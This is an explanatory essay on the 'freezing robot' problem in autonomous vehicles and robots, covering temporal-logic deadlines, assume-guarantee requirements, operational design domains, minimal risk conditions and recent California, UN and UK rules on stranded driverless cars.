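A robot in a crowd has to predict where people will be before it can choose a path between them. When the surroundings become too complex, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

One explanation is that predictions become less certain further into the future. Suppose a planner treats each person as a disc with a radius of 0.3 metres and adds 0.2 metres to the radius for every second of prediction. If two people walk side by side with their centres 2 metres apart, the gap between their discs is 1.4 metres now but shrinks by 0.4 metres for each second of prediction. If the robot needs 0.6 metres, the planner rejects this gap whenever the robot would take more than two seconds to reach it, even if the two people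 never move closer together. With enough people around, the planner rejects every gap.

More accurate predictions would help in this example, but Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty has "little to do with" the problem. People walking towards the robot in a row, with only half a metre between them, would probably make room if it kept coming. But a planner that predicts each person's path separately, without considering how people respond to the robot, will find no gap, however accurate its predictions are. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) accepts both explanations. Growing uncertainty can make a planner rule out gaps that exist, and a planner that doesn't anticipate cooperation overlooks gaps that people would create.

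Trautman and Krause's argument suggests joint prediction as the remedy, which means forecasting how the people and the robot will adjust to one another. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, a follow-up to the 2010 paper, presents such a model and argues that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates human cooperation.

Later work suggests that a better forecast does not by itself produce better navigation. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) gave a real robot a learned model of how pedestrians move around one another. The model's predictions were accurate, but the robot moved no more safely or efficiently than when it assumed that everyone would keep walking at their current velocity. The experiment did not measure freezing, and a model of how pedestrians react to each other may not capture how they react to a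 robot.

Sinhmar and colleagues point to a difficulty with any method that predicts how a person will respond before choosing the robot's action. The person's response depends on that action.

Another approach is to keep the robot out of places where it is likely to freeze. *Frozone* (2020) describes a robot that estimates where those places are and steers round them. It froze less often than robots using existing methods, but its developers say they cannot prevent freezing altogether unless people cooperate. Joint prediction has the same limit. A robot can use it to predict that people will probably make room, but it must still be able to stop if they don't, and may then get stuck again.

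### Checking the rules one by one

An analyst can look for all of these standstills with three questions about each safety rule:

1. What does the system do while the rule forbids it to move?
2. What event ends that state?
3. Does that event depend on another party that is also waiting?

| Rule | While the rule forbids motion | What ends that state | Is another party also waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|
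| Give way to the right | The car waits at the line | The car on the right leaves | Yes, if that car is also giving way |
| Never touch a fixed obstacle | The robot stands against its edge | A sideways push or a new route | No, so the robot may wait for ever |
| Keep a minimum distance from other robots | The robot stops at that distance | The other robot moves away | Yes, if it follows the same rule |
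| Take only paths that are predicted to be clear | The robot stands still | People move away or make room | Perhaps, if they are waiting for the robot to move |

The second question needs a specific answer. "The road clears" is too vague, because it leaves out who clears it and why they would. If the wait ends when a remote operator gives permission, the analyst should also ask what the car does if no operator is free. If no event is certain to end the wait, the developers need to add one, such as a time limit after which the system has to look for another route.

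Imagining an exact copy of the system in the other party's place helps answer the third question. The rule "wait until the other car has gone" looks harmless when the other driver is an impatient human. If both cars follow it, they will wait forever unless they have a tie-break, and the developers should check that the tie-break still works when one car misreads the situation.

Some standstills appear only when rules combine. Suppose a lorry has parked in a car's lane. One rule forbids the car from crossing the solid centre line, and another requires it to stay a metre away from parked vehicles. Under the first rule alone, the car might squeeze past within its lane, and under the second alone, it could cross the line and overtake. Under both, it has to wait until the lorry moves. The analyst must therefore ask the three questions again about groups of rules. A list of 30 rules contains 435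 pairs, so it makes sense to start with rules that can apply in the same place at the same time.

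## Writing a mission requirement that a stationary system fails

Even after an analyst removes every deadlock from a car's safety rules, a car that never sets off will still satisfy them. The specification also needs a mission requirement that this car fails. The obvious wording, "the car eventually reaches its destination", is impossible to test, and a parked car still satisfies several more careful wordings.

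### From "eventually" to a deadline

Engineers often write requirements for autonomous systems in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". □*p* means *p* holds now and in every later state. ◇*p* means *p* holds now or in some later state. So "never collide" is □¬collision, and "eventually reach the station" is ◇station.

The second formula is a liveness property. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç note in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that a finite part of a trace can never show that a liveness property has been violated. No test can therefore fail a parked car on ◇station.

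◇station is also weaker than what the passenger wants. Suppose a car can wait any number of minutes before it leaves. Every run reaches the station, but whatever limit the passenger names, some run exceeds it. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) point out that designers tend to read "eventually" as "within some bound", although LTL sets none. They extend the logic with a "prompt" version of the operator, which requires a bound to exist and so excludes this car. A tester also needs to know what the bound is.

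The writer therefore has to set a deadline, as in ◇[0, 30] station, meaning the car reaches the station within 30 minutes. Nothing the car does later can undo a missed deadline, so this is a safety property in the logical sense, even though it requires the car to go somewhere. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, explained that a deadline has this effect because time keeps advancing whatever the system does. Anyone who tests in simulation should check that the simulator's clock does too. If it advances only when some vehicle acts, two deadlocked cars will stop the clock and never miss their deadline.

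### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators, with time limits, to measured quantities such as speed and distance. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) use it to test simulated driverless cars in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*. One form they describe is the reactive requirement, in which a second event must follow within a set time whenever the first occurs. *Bounded Response*, a template for such requirements, gives the example of a machine whose user must learn of a malfunction within 11 time units.

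In this form, "within 60 seconds of arriving, the car has cleared the junction" becomes

□(arrives → ◇[0, 60] *d* ≥ 0).

Here "arrives" is true at the moment the front of the car reaches the stop line, and *d* is how far the rear bumper is past the far edge of the junction, in metres, so it is negative until the whole car is across. Suppose the rear bumper has 20 metres to cover, so *d* = −20 on arrival.

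Besides a pass or a fail, STL can give each run a *robustness*, a number that is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. For the condition *d* ≥ 0, the robustness at any moment is *d*. For "eventually" it is the highest value in the interval, and for "always" the lowest, as *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) sets out.

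In the first of two runs, the car waits for 41 seconds, accelerates at 2.5 m/s² for four seconds and then continues at 10 m/s. In the second, it never leaves the line.

| Seconds after arrival | *d* in the first run (m) | *d* in the second run (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −20 |
| 41 | −20 | −20 |
| 43 | −15 | −20 |
| 45 | 0 | −20 |
| 60 | 150 | −20 |
| **Highest value** | **150** | **−20** |

The first car clears the junction at 45 seconds and has a robustness of 150 metres. The second fails with a robustness of −20 metres. If it had crept three metres over the line and stopped, it would have failed with −17. A program that searches for failures can use such differences to keep changing the scenario in whichever direction lowers the robustness. Tuncali and colleagues search for failing runs in this way.

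The 150 metres measures how far past the junction the car had driven by the deadline, so a car that also cleared at 45 seconds but pulled over five metres further on would score only 5. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) uses *time robustness*, which measures the margin in time instead. The first car could have cleared 15 seconds later and still passed, so its margin against delay is 15 seconds. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) treats earlier and later shifts separately.

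Short recordings can also make the oracle fail a car too early. If the recording stops after 30 seconds, the highest value so far is −20 in both runs, so an oracle that takes the maximum of the recorded values will fail both cars. Each recording should last at least 60 seconds after the final arrival. If it is shorter, the oracle should report an unfinished crossing as undecided.

### How a parked car gets a perfect score

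A car parked at the kerb still satisfies the junction formula, because it never arrives at the junction. Since "arrives" is either true or false, an oracle can give it the value +∞ when true and −∞ when false. The value of "if *p* then *q*" is the higher of the values of "not *p*" and *q*, so the formula has the value +∞ at every moment when the car isn't arriving. The parked car therefore scores +∞ for the whole run, which is higher than the score of the car that crossed.

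The developers therefore also need the station requirement. Its clock should start when the passenger asks to leave, because the car cannot prevent that request by standing still.

Requirements written in STL can still permit a car to remain stationary. Tuncali and colleagues give five examples: the car does not collide, its sensors detect visible obstacles in time, errors in locating an object do not last too long, no collision follows soon after a sensor fault, and the car does not brake hard needlessly or too often. They use these examples to illustrate the logic, and two include a time limit for the sensors to recover. A parked car with good sensors could satisfy all five if it does not brake hard.

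### Choosing the deadline and the measure of progress

A short deadline fails cars that are behaving well. Suppose the developers record 1,000 crossings that cars completed unaided, of which 40 took more than 60 seconds and only two took more than 120. Extending the deadline from 60 to 120 seconds would have cut false alarms from 40 to two. But with the longer deadline, a stuck car blocks the junction for another minute before anyone finds out. The developers can use both limits, so that a remote operator looks at the car after 60 seconds and the run counts as a failure after 120.

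A deadline's starting point matters as much as its length. If a traffic light stays red for 90 seconds, a car that arrives as it turns red and obeys it will miss a 60-second deadline. Starting the clock when the light turns green solves this. The trigger should come from the simulator or an independent sensor rather than the car's own planner, because a frozen planner may never detect that the junction is clear, and the clock would then never start.

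With only a 30-minute deadline for the whole trip, a car that gets stuck in the second minute doesn't fail until the 30 minutes are up, so it helps to require progress along the way. The easiest rule to check is "never stationary for more than three minutes", but a car that creeps forward ten centimetres a minute passes, and so does a car that endlessly circles the block. Requiring a minimum distance travelled catches the creeping car but not the circling one. Requiring the remaining distance to fall catches both, but causes false alarms when a car makes a sensible detour.

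Another option is to count task steps, such as collecting the passenger, joining the motorway and reaching the drop-off point. Steps also suit software agents, which have no position to measure, but a standstill during a long step goes unnoticed until that step's deadline. For a vehicle, remaining distance with a generous time limit is probably the best default, since most detours are short.

### One car or all of them

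An operator who watches the junction as a whole might write "in every 60 seconds, some car clears it". On a busy main road, 600 cars an hour could satisfy that while one car on the side road waits all afternoon. To exclude this kind of starvation, the requirement has to apply to each car separately:

for every car *i*, □(arrivesᵢ → ◇[0, 60] clearedᵢ).

The clock for each car should start when it reaches the front of its queue. The fifth car in line may then take up to five minutes, because it and the four cars ahead of it each have 60 seconds. If that is too long, the developers also need to limit the time spent queuing. The system-wide version is still worth keeping as a quick check for gridlock.

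### Assumptions about the surroundings

No car can guarantee that it will clear a junction within 60 seconds. If the cross traffic never leaves a gap, the car has to miss its deadline or risk a collision, so no design can satisfy both requirements. Tuncali and colleagues warn that "do not collide" has a similar problem, because a test program that is free to steer other vehicles into the car can cause collisions that no car could avoid. They suggest adding assumptions about when the car should be able to avoid a collision.

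A requirement in *assume-guarantee* form states what the system must do provided that its surroundings behave in a certain way. For tasks that need an opportunity, the assumption is often one of *fairness*, meaning that the opportunity keeps coming back. In LTL this is □◇gap: at every moment, there is another gap still to come. No finite test can refute this either, so the assumption needs a time limit too:

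□((arrives ∧ ◇[0, 45] gap) → ◇[0, 60] *d* ≥ 0).

Here "gap" marks the start of at least eight seconds without cross traffic. Suppose the gap in the first run began at 40 seconds, and the car took one second to react and four to cross. If the gap had begun at 45 seconds, the car would have cleared at 50, with ten seconds to spare. A deadline calculated this way is easier to defend than a round number. The conditions in an operational design domain are assumptions of the same kind as the one about the gap.

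The assumption belongs inside the brackets, next to the arrival it concerns. Suppose the developers instead wrote "if a gap always comes within 45 seconds, then every car clears within 60". One missing gap at four o'clock would make the assumption false for the whole recording, so the requirement would pass even if a car had been stuck since noon.

An assumption can also be too strong. "No other vehicle is near the junction" would exempt the car from the requirement in nearly every situation that matters. A system may be able to make an assumption false by its own behaviour. If the assumption is "nothing blocks the junction", a car that stops in the middle blocks it and no longer has to clear it. The wording should be "nothing *else* blocks the junction".

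*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives an example of a system that meets its specification by doing nothing. The example, retold here with taxis, assumes that a customer will always call again, and that the customer will never do so before the taxi from the last call has come. The taxi firm guarantees to send a taxi immediately after every call. If it never sends one, the customer has to either call again too early or stop calling. Either way an assumption is false, so the firm has met its specification. According to the paper, the standard way of handling assumptions achieves "Be Correct" but not "Don't Be Lazy".

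The same problem can arise when two driverless cars' requirements each depend on an assumption about the other car. Suppose car A must go if car B eventually goes, and B must go if A eventually goes. If both wait for ever, as at the two-car crossing, both assumptions are false and both cars satisfy their requirements. Each car's developers might think their assumption about the other car is reasonable. The remedy is to write one requirement for both cars, with assumptions only about things outside the pair.

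*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) proposes a test under which an assumption passes only if the surroundings can satisfy it whatever the system does. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a software analysis that helps to apply this test by finding situations from which a system can force its surroundings to break an assumption. In one example, it found several such situations, and none remained after a change to the specification. In *Designing Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2021), Mallozzi writes robots' requirements as pairs of assumptions and guarantees so that software can check them for conflicts and omissions.

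The test oracle should report a run with a broken assumption separately from a pass. If no gap appears within 45 seconds in 90 of 100 runs, at most ten runs show that the car can clear the junction, even if none of the 100 fails.

### Borrowing wording from robotic mission patterns

Developers need not invent every formula themselves. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and distilled them into 22 patterns for movement, avoidance and reactions to events. Each has a description, examples and a formula. A robot that never moves fails some of these patterns and satisfies others:

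| Pattern | Formula | Result for a robot that never moves |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | ◇*l*₁ ∧ ◇*l*₂ | Fails, because it cannot be in both places |
| Delayed reaction | □(*p* → ◇*l*) | Fails if *p* happens and the robot is not at *l* |
| Wait | *l* U *p* | Passes if it starts at *l* and *p* happens |
| Global avoidance | □¬*l* | Passes unless it starts at *l* |

The formula *l* U *p*, where U is the "until" operator, means that the robot stays at *l* until *p* happens, and that *p* does happen. The robot may leave after *p* but doesn't have to. A developer who wants a robot to wait for a signal and then go must combine "wait" with a delayed reaction, in which *p* is the signal and the robot's next location replaces *l*. The developer also has to assume that the signal will come, because if it never does, a robot that keeps waiting violates the pattern.

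"Visit" and "delayed reaction" have no deadline. A second catalogue, *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2024), adds 22 patterns for time, probability, energy and other quantities. Its "timeout" pattern doesn't supply the missing deadline, because the formula requires only that the mission not be running from time *v* onwards. In the paper's example, each robot in a team has a fixed time to collect samples and return home, but a robot that never starts also satisfies the formula. To make that robot fail, the developer also has to require that the mission be complete by time *v*.

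The patterns also help with ambiguity. "Visit the kitchen and the office" may or may not mean that the kitchen comes first. Two of the 2019 paper's authors independently chose patterns to express 436 requirements from existing robot applications. They agreed on 112. At least one of them found another 102 ambiguous, and 66 did not fit the catalogue. They chose different patterns for the remaining 156, although neither saw any ambiguity. Developers who use the patterns could also have two people translate each requirement separately. If the results differ, the requirement needs rewriting.

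### Stating safety and progress together

A developer can also put safety and mission requirements into one formula. In *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections*, Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024) require each car to reach its goal eventually, always obey the traffic rules and always stay out of the danger zones around cars with higher priority. They then compute whether any course of steering and acceleration would satisfy all three requirements within a fixed time. This check can reveal an impossible requirement, so that the developer doesn't mistake it for a fault in the car. They note that larger danger zones make cars drive more conservatively, while zones that are too small increase the risk that a car with priority will leave its own zone.

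Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, go further and prove that cars can meet such requirements without traffic lights. In their model, cars queue in lanes and time passes in rounds. In each round, a car at the front of its queue either goes or waits. A protocol for the cars must satisfy three conditions:

- **Validity:** a car goes only if it is at the front of its queue.
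- **Safety:** two cars go in the same round only if their paths are compatible.
- **Liveness:** every car at the front of a queue eventually goes.

If every car always waits, the first two conditions hold and only liveness fails. Because liveness applies to each car, it rules out starvation as well as deadlock. It also covers cars further back, since each reaches the front once those ahead have gone.

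The proofs start from a policy that determines which moves are permitted in each round. The policy must never permit conflicting moves in the same round, and it must be fair, meaning that it permits every move again and again. A car goes if it knows that it is at the front and that its move is permitted. A car *knows* a fact if that fact is true in every situation consistent with the car's information. A car may also go without permission if it knows that its move is compatible with those of all cars that have priority over it. Priority rotates among the lanes.

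Alpturer and colleagues prove that this rule gives validity and safety if the cars act synchronously and can always determine what the policy permits and whose turn it is. With a fair policy, it also gives liveness, because a car at the front stays there until it goes, the policy eventually permits its move, and the car can detect when that happens. They also prove that no other protocol satisfying the three conditions improves on theirs by letting extra cars through in the first round where the two differ. Their versions for cars that broadcast nothing, and for cars that broadcast their lane and intended exit, keep these guarantees even when some broadcasts fail.

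These proofs are about a model, and liveness in the model has no deadline. One of the example policies, a cyclic traffic light, does provide a deadline. It has four groups of compatible moves and permits each group in every fourth round. If a round lasts 15 seconds, a car that has just missed its turn waits three rounds and crosses in the fourth, so it clears the junction within 60 seconds of reaching the front. Another example policy gives priority to ambulances, but only to a finite number of them, because an endless stream could starve everyone else.

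The model also assumes that no car breaks down and blocks its lane. A developer who reuses the three conditions has to state that assumption and decide what the cars behind a broken-down vehicle should do.

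## Stating the operating conditions and the rules for stopping

A driverless car's mission requirement to make progress applies only inside its operational design domain (ODD). If conditions move outside the ODD during a trip, the car has to get back inside it or stop in a permitted way.

Let *D* be true whenever conditions are inside the domain, and let □[0, 30] *D* mean that *D* holds throughout the next 30 minutes. The two duties are then

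□((request ∧ □[0, 30] *D*) → ◇[0, 30] station)

□(¬*D* → ◇[0, 2] (*D* ∨ permitted stop)).

On a showery day, a car can still satisfy these formulas without ever leaving the kerb. If a shower takes conditions outside the domain for one minute in every 20, no 30-minute stretch lies wholly inside the domain, so the first duty never applies. The end of each shower satisfies the second duty. Requirements with shorter time limits, such as clearing each junction within 60 seconds, help because they apply between showers.

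A car that has made a permitted stop also satisfies the second formula for as long as conditions stay bad, even if it blocks a driveway. The developers need another requirement on how soon someone must restart or collect the car.

### Describing the domain

The standard definition of an ODD comes from J3016, in which the engineering body SAE International sets out the levels of driving automation. Under this definition, an ODD can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and can require certain traffic or road features to be present or absent. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the state rules adopted in April 2026, uses almost the same wording and cites the 2021 version of J3016.

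ISO 34503, an international standard for writing ODDs, groups their attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The draft United Nations rules require similar information. Manufacturers must describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

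A small domain for a city taxi might look like this:

| Group | Attribute | Inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Roads | Mapped streets with limits up to 50 km/h and no railway crossings |
| Scenery | Junctions | Stop signs, and traffic signals with or without power |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | Up to 10 mm an hour, averaged over five minutes |
| Environmental conditions | Visibility | At least 150 metres |
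| Environmental conditions | Standing water | No deeper than 5 cm |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, at any density |

Two testers using the same gauge would agree on whether rain had reached 10 mm an hour, but they could disagree on whether it was "heavy". The averaging period matters because, without it, a splash from a passing lorry could take the car out of its domain for a second. Like the trigger for a deadline, the reading should come from a source other than the car, such as a weather station.

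Rain usually builds up gradually, so a car can turn back or decline a trip before it leaves its ODD, but a power cut comes without warning. An order from the authorities can also take a vehicle outside its ODD. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) describes driverless lorries that the authorities may need to direct off a freeway. If the alternate route lies outside a lorry's ODD, the lorry may have to go to a minimal risk condition, and would then stop instead of taking the route as instructed.

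### Domains that are too narrow or incomplete

Imagine that a taxi gets stuck on 12 of 100 trips, and that ten of those failures happen on the 30 trips in rain above 2 mm an hour. If the developers lower the rain limit from 10 mm an hour to 2 mm, only 70 trips and two failures remain inside the domain. The success rate rises from 88% to 97%, although the car has not changed. The developers could exclude the last two failures as well by narrowing the domain further.

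The trick becomes visible if the developers also report completed trips as a share of all the trips that passengers requested. If the taxi now declines trips in the rain, that share falls from 88% to 68%. It also helps to set the operating domain before testing starts and to derive it from the taxi's purpose, so that the domain for a taxi service in a rainy city includes rain.

California's rules only partly prevent this error. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the manufacturer identifies the domain. For an ordinary car, it must first complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout that domain. This makes it harder to claim a wide domain after testing in only a small part of it, but the manufacturer can still choose a narrow one.

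The manufacturer must also certify that its vehicles cannot operate autonomously outside the domain. The state's definitions include a fallback, in which the system itself brings the car to a minimal risk condition after leaving its domain. The rule therefore doesn't require an immediate switch-off, which would stop a car in the middle of a junction when the power fails.

The opposite error is to include a condition in the domain without stating what counts as progress under it. The taxi's domain includes signals without power. If its junction deadline starts only when the light turns green, which is right for a working signal, the deadline never starts at a signal without power. The taxi can then wait at the line until the power returns without leaving its domain, harming anyone or missing a deadline.

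### An entry for a traffic signal without power

To close that gap, the developers can write an entry with four parts:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Condition | The map shows a signal at the junction, and every lamp facing the car stays dark for three seconds |
| Required behaviour | The car stops at the line, treats the junction as an all-way stop and goes when its turn comes |
| Time limit | The car clears the junction within 60 seconds of reaching the line, provided that a usable gap of at least eight seconds begins within 45 |
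| Permitted fallback | If it has not cleared after 120 seconds, the car takes another route or pulls over outside the traffic lanes within a further 60 seconds |

The condition includes the map because an unlit signal is easy to miss at night, and a car that misses it may drive through. The three-second threshold distinguishes a dead signal from a flashing one, which is also dark between flashes.

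An all-way stop can bring back the circular wait from the crossroads without signals, so the required behaviour needs a tie-break. The tie-break cannot rely on a fleet's private protocol, because human drivers will not know it. One option is for each car to wait a short random time, then edge forward if nobody else has moved and stop again if somebody has.

The entry makes no allowance for a car that is waiting for advice. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said after the December 2025 blackout in San Francisco that a backlog of confirmation requests had delayed some of its cars at dark signals. To see how such a backlog can arise, suppose that each of 300 cars meets a dark signal after every three minutes of driving and asks a remote operator for confirmation. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 20 operators can give 40 answers a minute. Each car then gets an answer every 7.5 minutes on average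 and spends 4.5 of those minutes stopped at a signal, so about 180 of the 300 cars are stationary at any moment. Cutting each stop to 30 seconds would take at least 43 operators, even if the requests arrived evenly.

So the car should be able to meet the time limit without a reply. Regulators have begun to consider this problem. A British paper on remote support, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, raises the possibility of new UN requirements for how a system performs when expected support does not come.

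### Whether a stop in a traffic lane can count

The fallback in the table rules out stopping in a traffic lane, but standard definitions of a minimal risk condition do not. California's definition requires a stable, stopped condition but does not specify where the vehicle must stop.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, argued in an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2022) that the minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. At SAE level 3, the system drives but a human must take over when needed. At level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. J3016 lets that condition vary with the failure, the ODD and the circumstances. Smith objects that if the condition is merely whatever state the system can reach at the time, every system that can stop will always reach it. A car able to stop only in its own lane would then qualify as level 4, and level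 3 would cease to exist.

Smith therefore proposes two terms. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state that the car can reach given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition ignores the limits of the driving system. It is what a working driving system should achieve with that vehicle on that road. Smith applies the distinction to three events:

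| Event | Attainable | Expected | Has the driving system failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A blizzard makes a narrow road impassable | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane | No |
| A collision with a deer knocks out critical sensors | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder | Yes |

The minimum standard follows from the expected condition. A car must stop outside the active traffic lanes unless its surroundings or a part of the vehicle other than the driving system prevents it. Poor design does not lower the standard. If a driving system loses its main power supply and has no adequate backup, the expected condition stays the same and the system fails to meet it.

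Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to distinguish from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. But J3016 already relies on this distinction elsewhere.

The argument for a flexible term is that situations differ. In the British standards body BSI's definition, *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (laser range sensor) might have to halt at once. ISO 23793-1 (2024) likewise recognises both traffic-lane and road-shoulder stops. Cao, Griffon and colleagues (2021), in *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions*, add that a car starts this kind of manoeuvre because its system has reached a limit, so it may lack information it normally has. Crossing two lanes with impaired sensing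 to reach a shoulder could be worse than stopping.

Smith would not ask the shuttle to do that either. Under the proposal, a damaged system should still reduce the risk as far as it can, and calling the result a failure does not necessarily mean the design is bad. So the flexible view gives good reasons for permitting some lane stops, but not for counting them all as successes.

Smith's version is better for writing tests, because an oracle that accepts any attainable state will pass every car that stops. An oracle based on the expected state fails the car that hit the deer and passes the one with the broken driveshaft. This judgment depends on why each car stopped, so the developers must record the cause and any evidence that the car could not have reached a better place.

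However, the standard covers only part of what a stopping rule needs. A car can meet the standard by parking outside the traffic lanes but across the entrance to a fire station, or by staying on the shoulder for two days. The developers should list forbidden places, such as railway crossings and emergency exits, and set a time by which someone must collect the car.

A car that waits in its lane for remote advice may not have declared a minimal risk condition. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that a system that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way that a human driver would not, is arguably level 3. A requirement can avoid the argument over levels by limiting how long the car may stay stopped in a lane each time, whatever its software calls the stop.

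### California's rules on stopping and emergencies

California's latest rules give the state more ways to respond to stranded cars. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), manufacturers must describe how their system reaches a minimal risk condition and how a driverless car comes to a controlled stop if the system cannot reach one.

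Manufacturers have to report a "vehicle immobilization", which the rules define as a stop in an active lane after which a driverless car cannot continue and needs to be retrieved or driven by a human, on the scene or remotely. The definition doesn't cover a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then drives away by itself.

Previously, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could only suspend or revoke a permit. Now it can also cut a fleet's size, area or operating hours, or require a human in the car under certain conditions. A regulator may be more willing to use these new powers against a company whose cars obstruct traffic but rarely hit anything.

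California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a 30-second limit for responding to calls from first responders. If officials declare an emergency zone, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

The two-minute limit applies to the manufacturer's instruction. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of these zones after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute. The new definition requires the manufacturer to "issue direction" to its fleet. A manufacturer could therefore send the instruction on time while a stuck car stays where it is. The car must still leave, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the permit if it doesn't, but the announcement gives no deadline for leaving.

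If a car cannot leave by itself, people have to move it. Inside Global Tech reports that a manufacturer's plan for first responders must explain how to remove the vehicle from the road. The state's 2024 legislation also lets emergency officials move a car themselves.

These rules sometimes require a car to move, but only to get it out of the way. A car that left the zone and then parked for the rest of the day would comply.

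### The UN regulation

UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July 2026. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months of the notification. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country still has to incorporate the parallel Global Technical Regulation into its own law.

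Much of the global text concerns harm. For instance, a system must not cause a collision and must try to reduce the severity of any it cannot avoid. Sidley points out that the text sets no quantitative performance requirements. The draft UN Regulation's ban on unreasonable disruption to traffic comes closer to requiring progress. A car that stands still in a lane could violate this ban, but one that never leaves its depot could not.

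The UN texts are flexible about where a car stops. They use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is slightly weaker than "minimal risk condition". The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* notes that the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

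SAE has proposed clearer guidance. In a comment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, it says that a car that has left its ODD must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules. SAE also said that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In September 2026, Britain's open questions included how to define the condition and what obligations a manufacturer has after a car reaches it.

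Under draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a system should have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from police and similar officials in emergencies, including "give way" and "move out of way". A manufacturer may meet this expectation through remote intervention or by letting the official drive the car, so the driving system itself need not be able to move aside.

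### The UK Act and UL 4600

To qualify as self-driving under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be able to travel, and to do so autonomously, safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Since causing an unnecessary obstruction is an offence for human drivers in Britain, a badly placed stop could count against the vehicle.

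But the Act tests whether a car is able to drive, and sets no deadline for a trip. As under the European Commission's regulation, a car that cannot drive at all would fail, but one that occasionally strands its passengers might not. The details will depend on secondary rules and a statement of safety principles. In 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

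UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for the safety of autonomous products, has no pass/fail performance thresholds. Developers who follow it build a safety case, which must cover what the product does when it leaves its ODD. A car that often stops could have a sound safety case if its stops were safe enough. But the developers would have to consider the harm a stopped car can do, such as delaying an ambulance, and they would find it hard to argue that this risk is acceptable unless they limit where the car may stop and for how long.

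## Deciding how to weigh safety against completing the mission

A car's safety and mission requirements can conflict. For example, pulling out at a busy junction carries some risk, but waiting makes the passenger late. Taken literally, the "safety first" rule that many developers would choose would keep the car parked, because any driving carries some risk.

### Strict priority

If safety has strict priority, a planner compares its options by their risk of harm and considers the mission only to break a tie. Suppose a trip to the station has a one in ten million chance of injuring someone, and the developers score staying parked as zero risk. The car then stays parked. Making the car a thousand times safer doesn't change this, because the risk of driving is still one in ten billion. The mission requirement never affects the decision, since driving never ties with parking.

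Putting the mission first is no better, since the car would then accept any risk to arrive a second earlier.

Strict priority works well enough for judging a run that has already finished. A recorded trip either contains a collision or it doesn't, so a trip without one ties with staying parked on safety, and arrival at the station breaks the tie. But a planner has to choose before the trip, when it has only probabilities.

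Those probabilities are also too small to measure directly. The developers would need about 30 million trips without an injury to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in ten million. Yet under strict priority, a planner would choose a route with an estimated risk of 1.00 in ten million over one with 1.01, even if the first route took an hour longer and the difference in risk was only an estimation error.

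*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that gives safety priority without immobilising the car, because its safety layer ignores risks below a threshold. A mission layer drives the car with learned software. The separate safety layer runs a simpler obstacle detector, whose limits can be worked out mathematically, and intervenes if the mission layer has missed an obstacle that the car might hit. An obstacle counts as a collision risk only if it and the car could occupy the same space within the time the car needs to stop. On a clear road nothing meets this condition, so the mission layer keeps driving.

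### A risk limit below which the mission decides

Developers can apply the same idea to a whole trip. They set a limit, say a one in a million chance of injury, and treat every option below it as safe enough. The planner then picks the fastest of those options. The trip to the station has a one in ten million chance of injury, well below the limit, so the car sets off.

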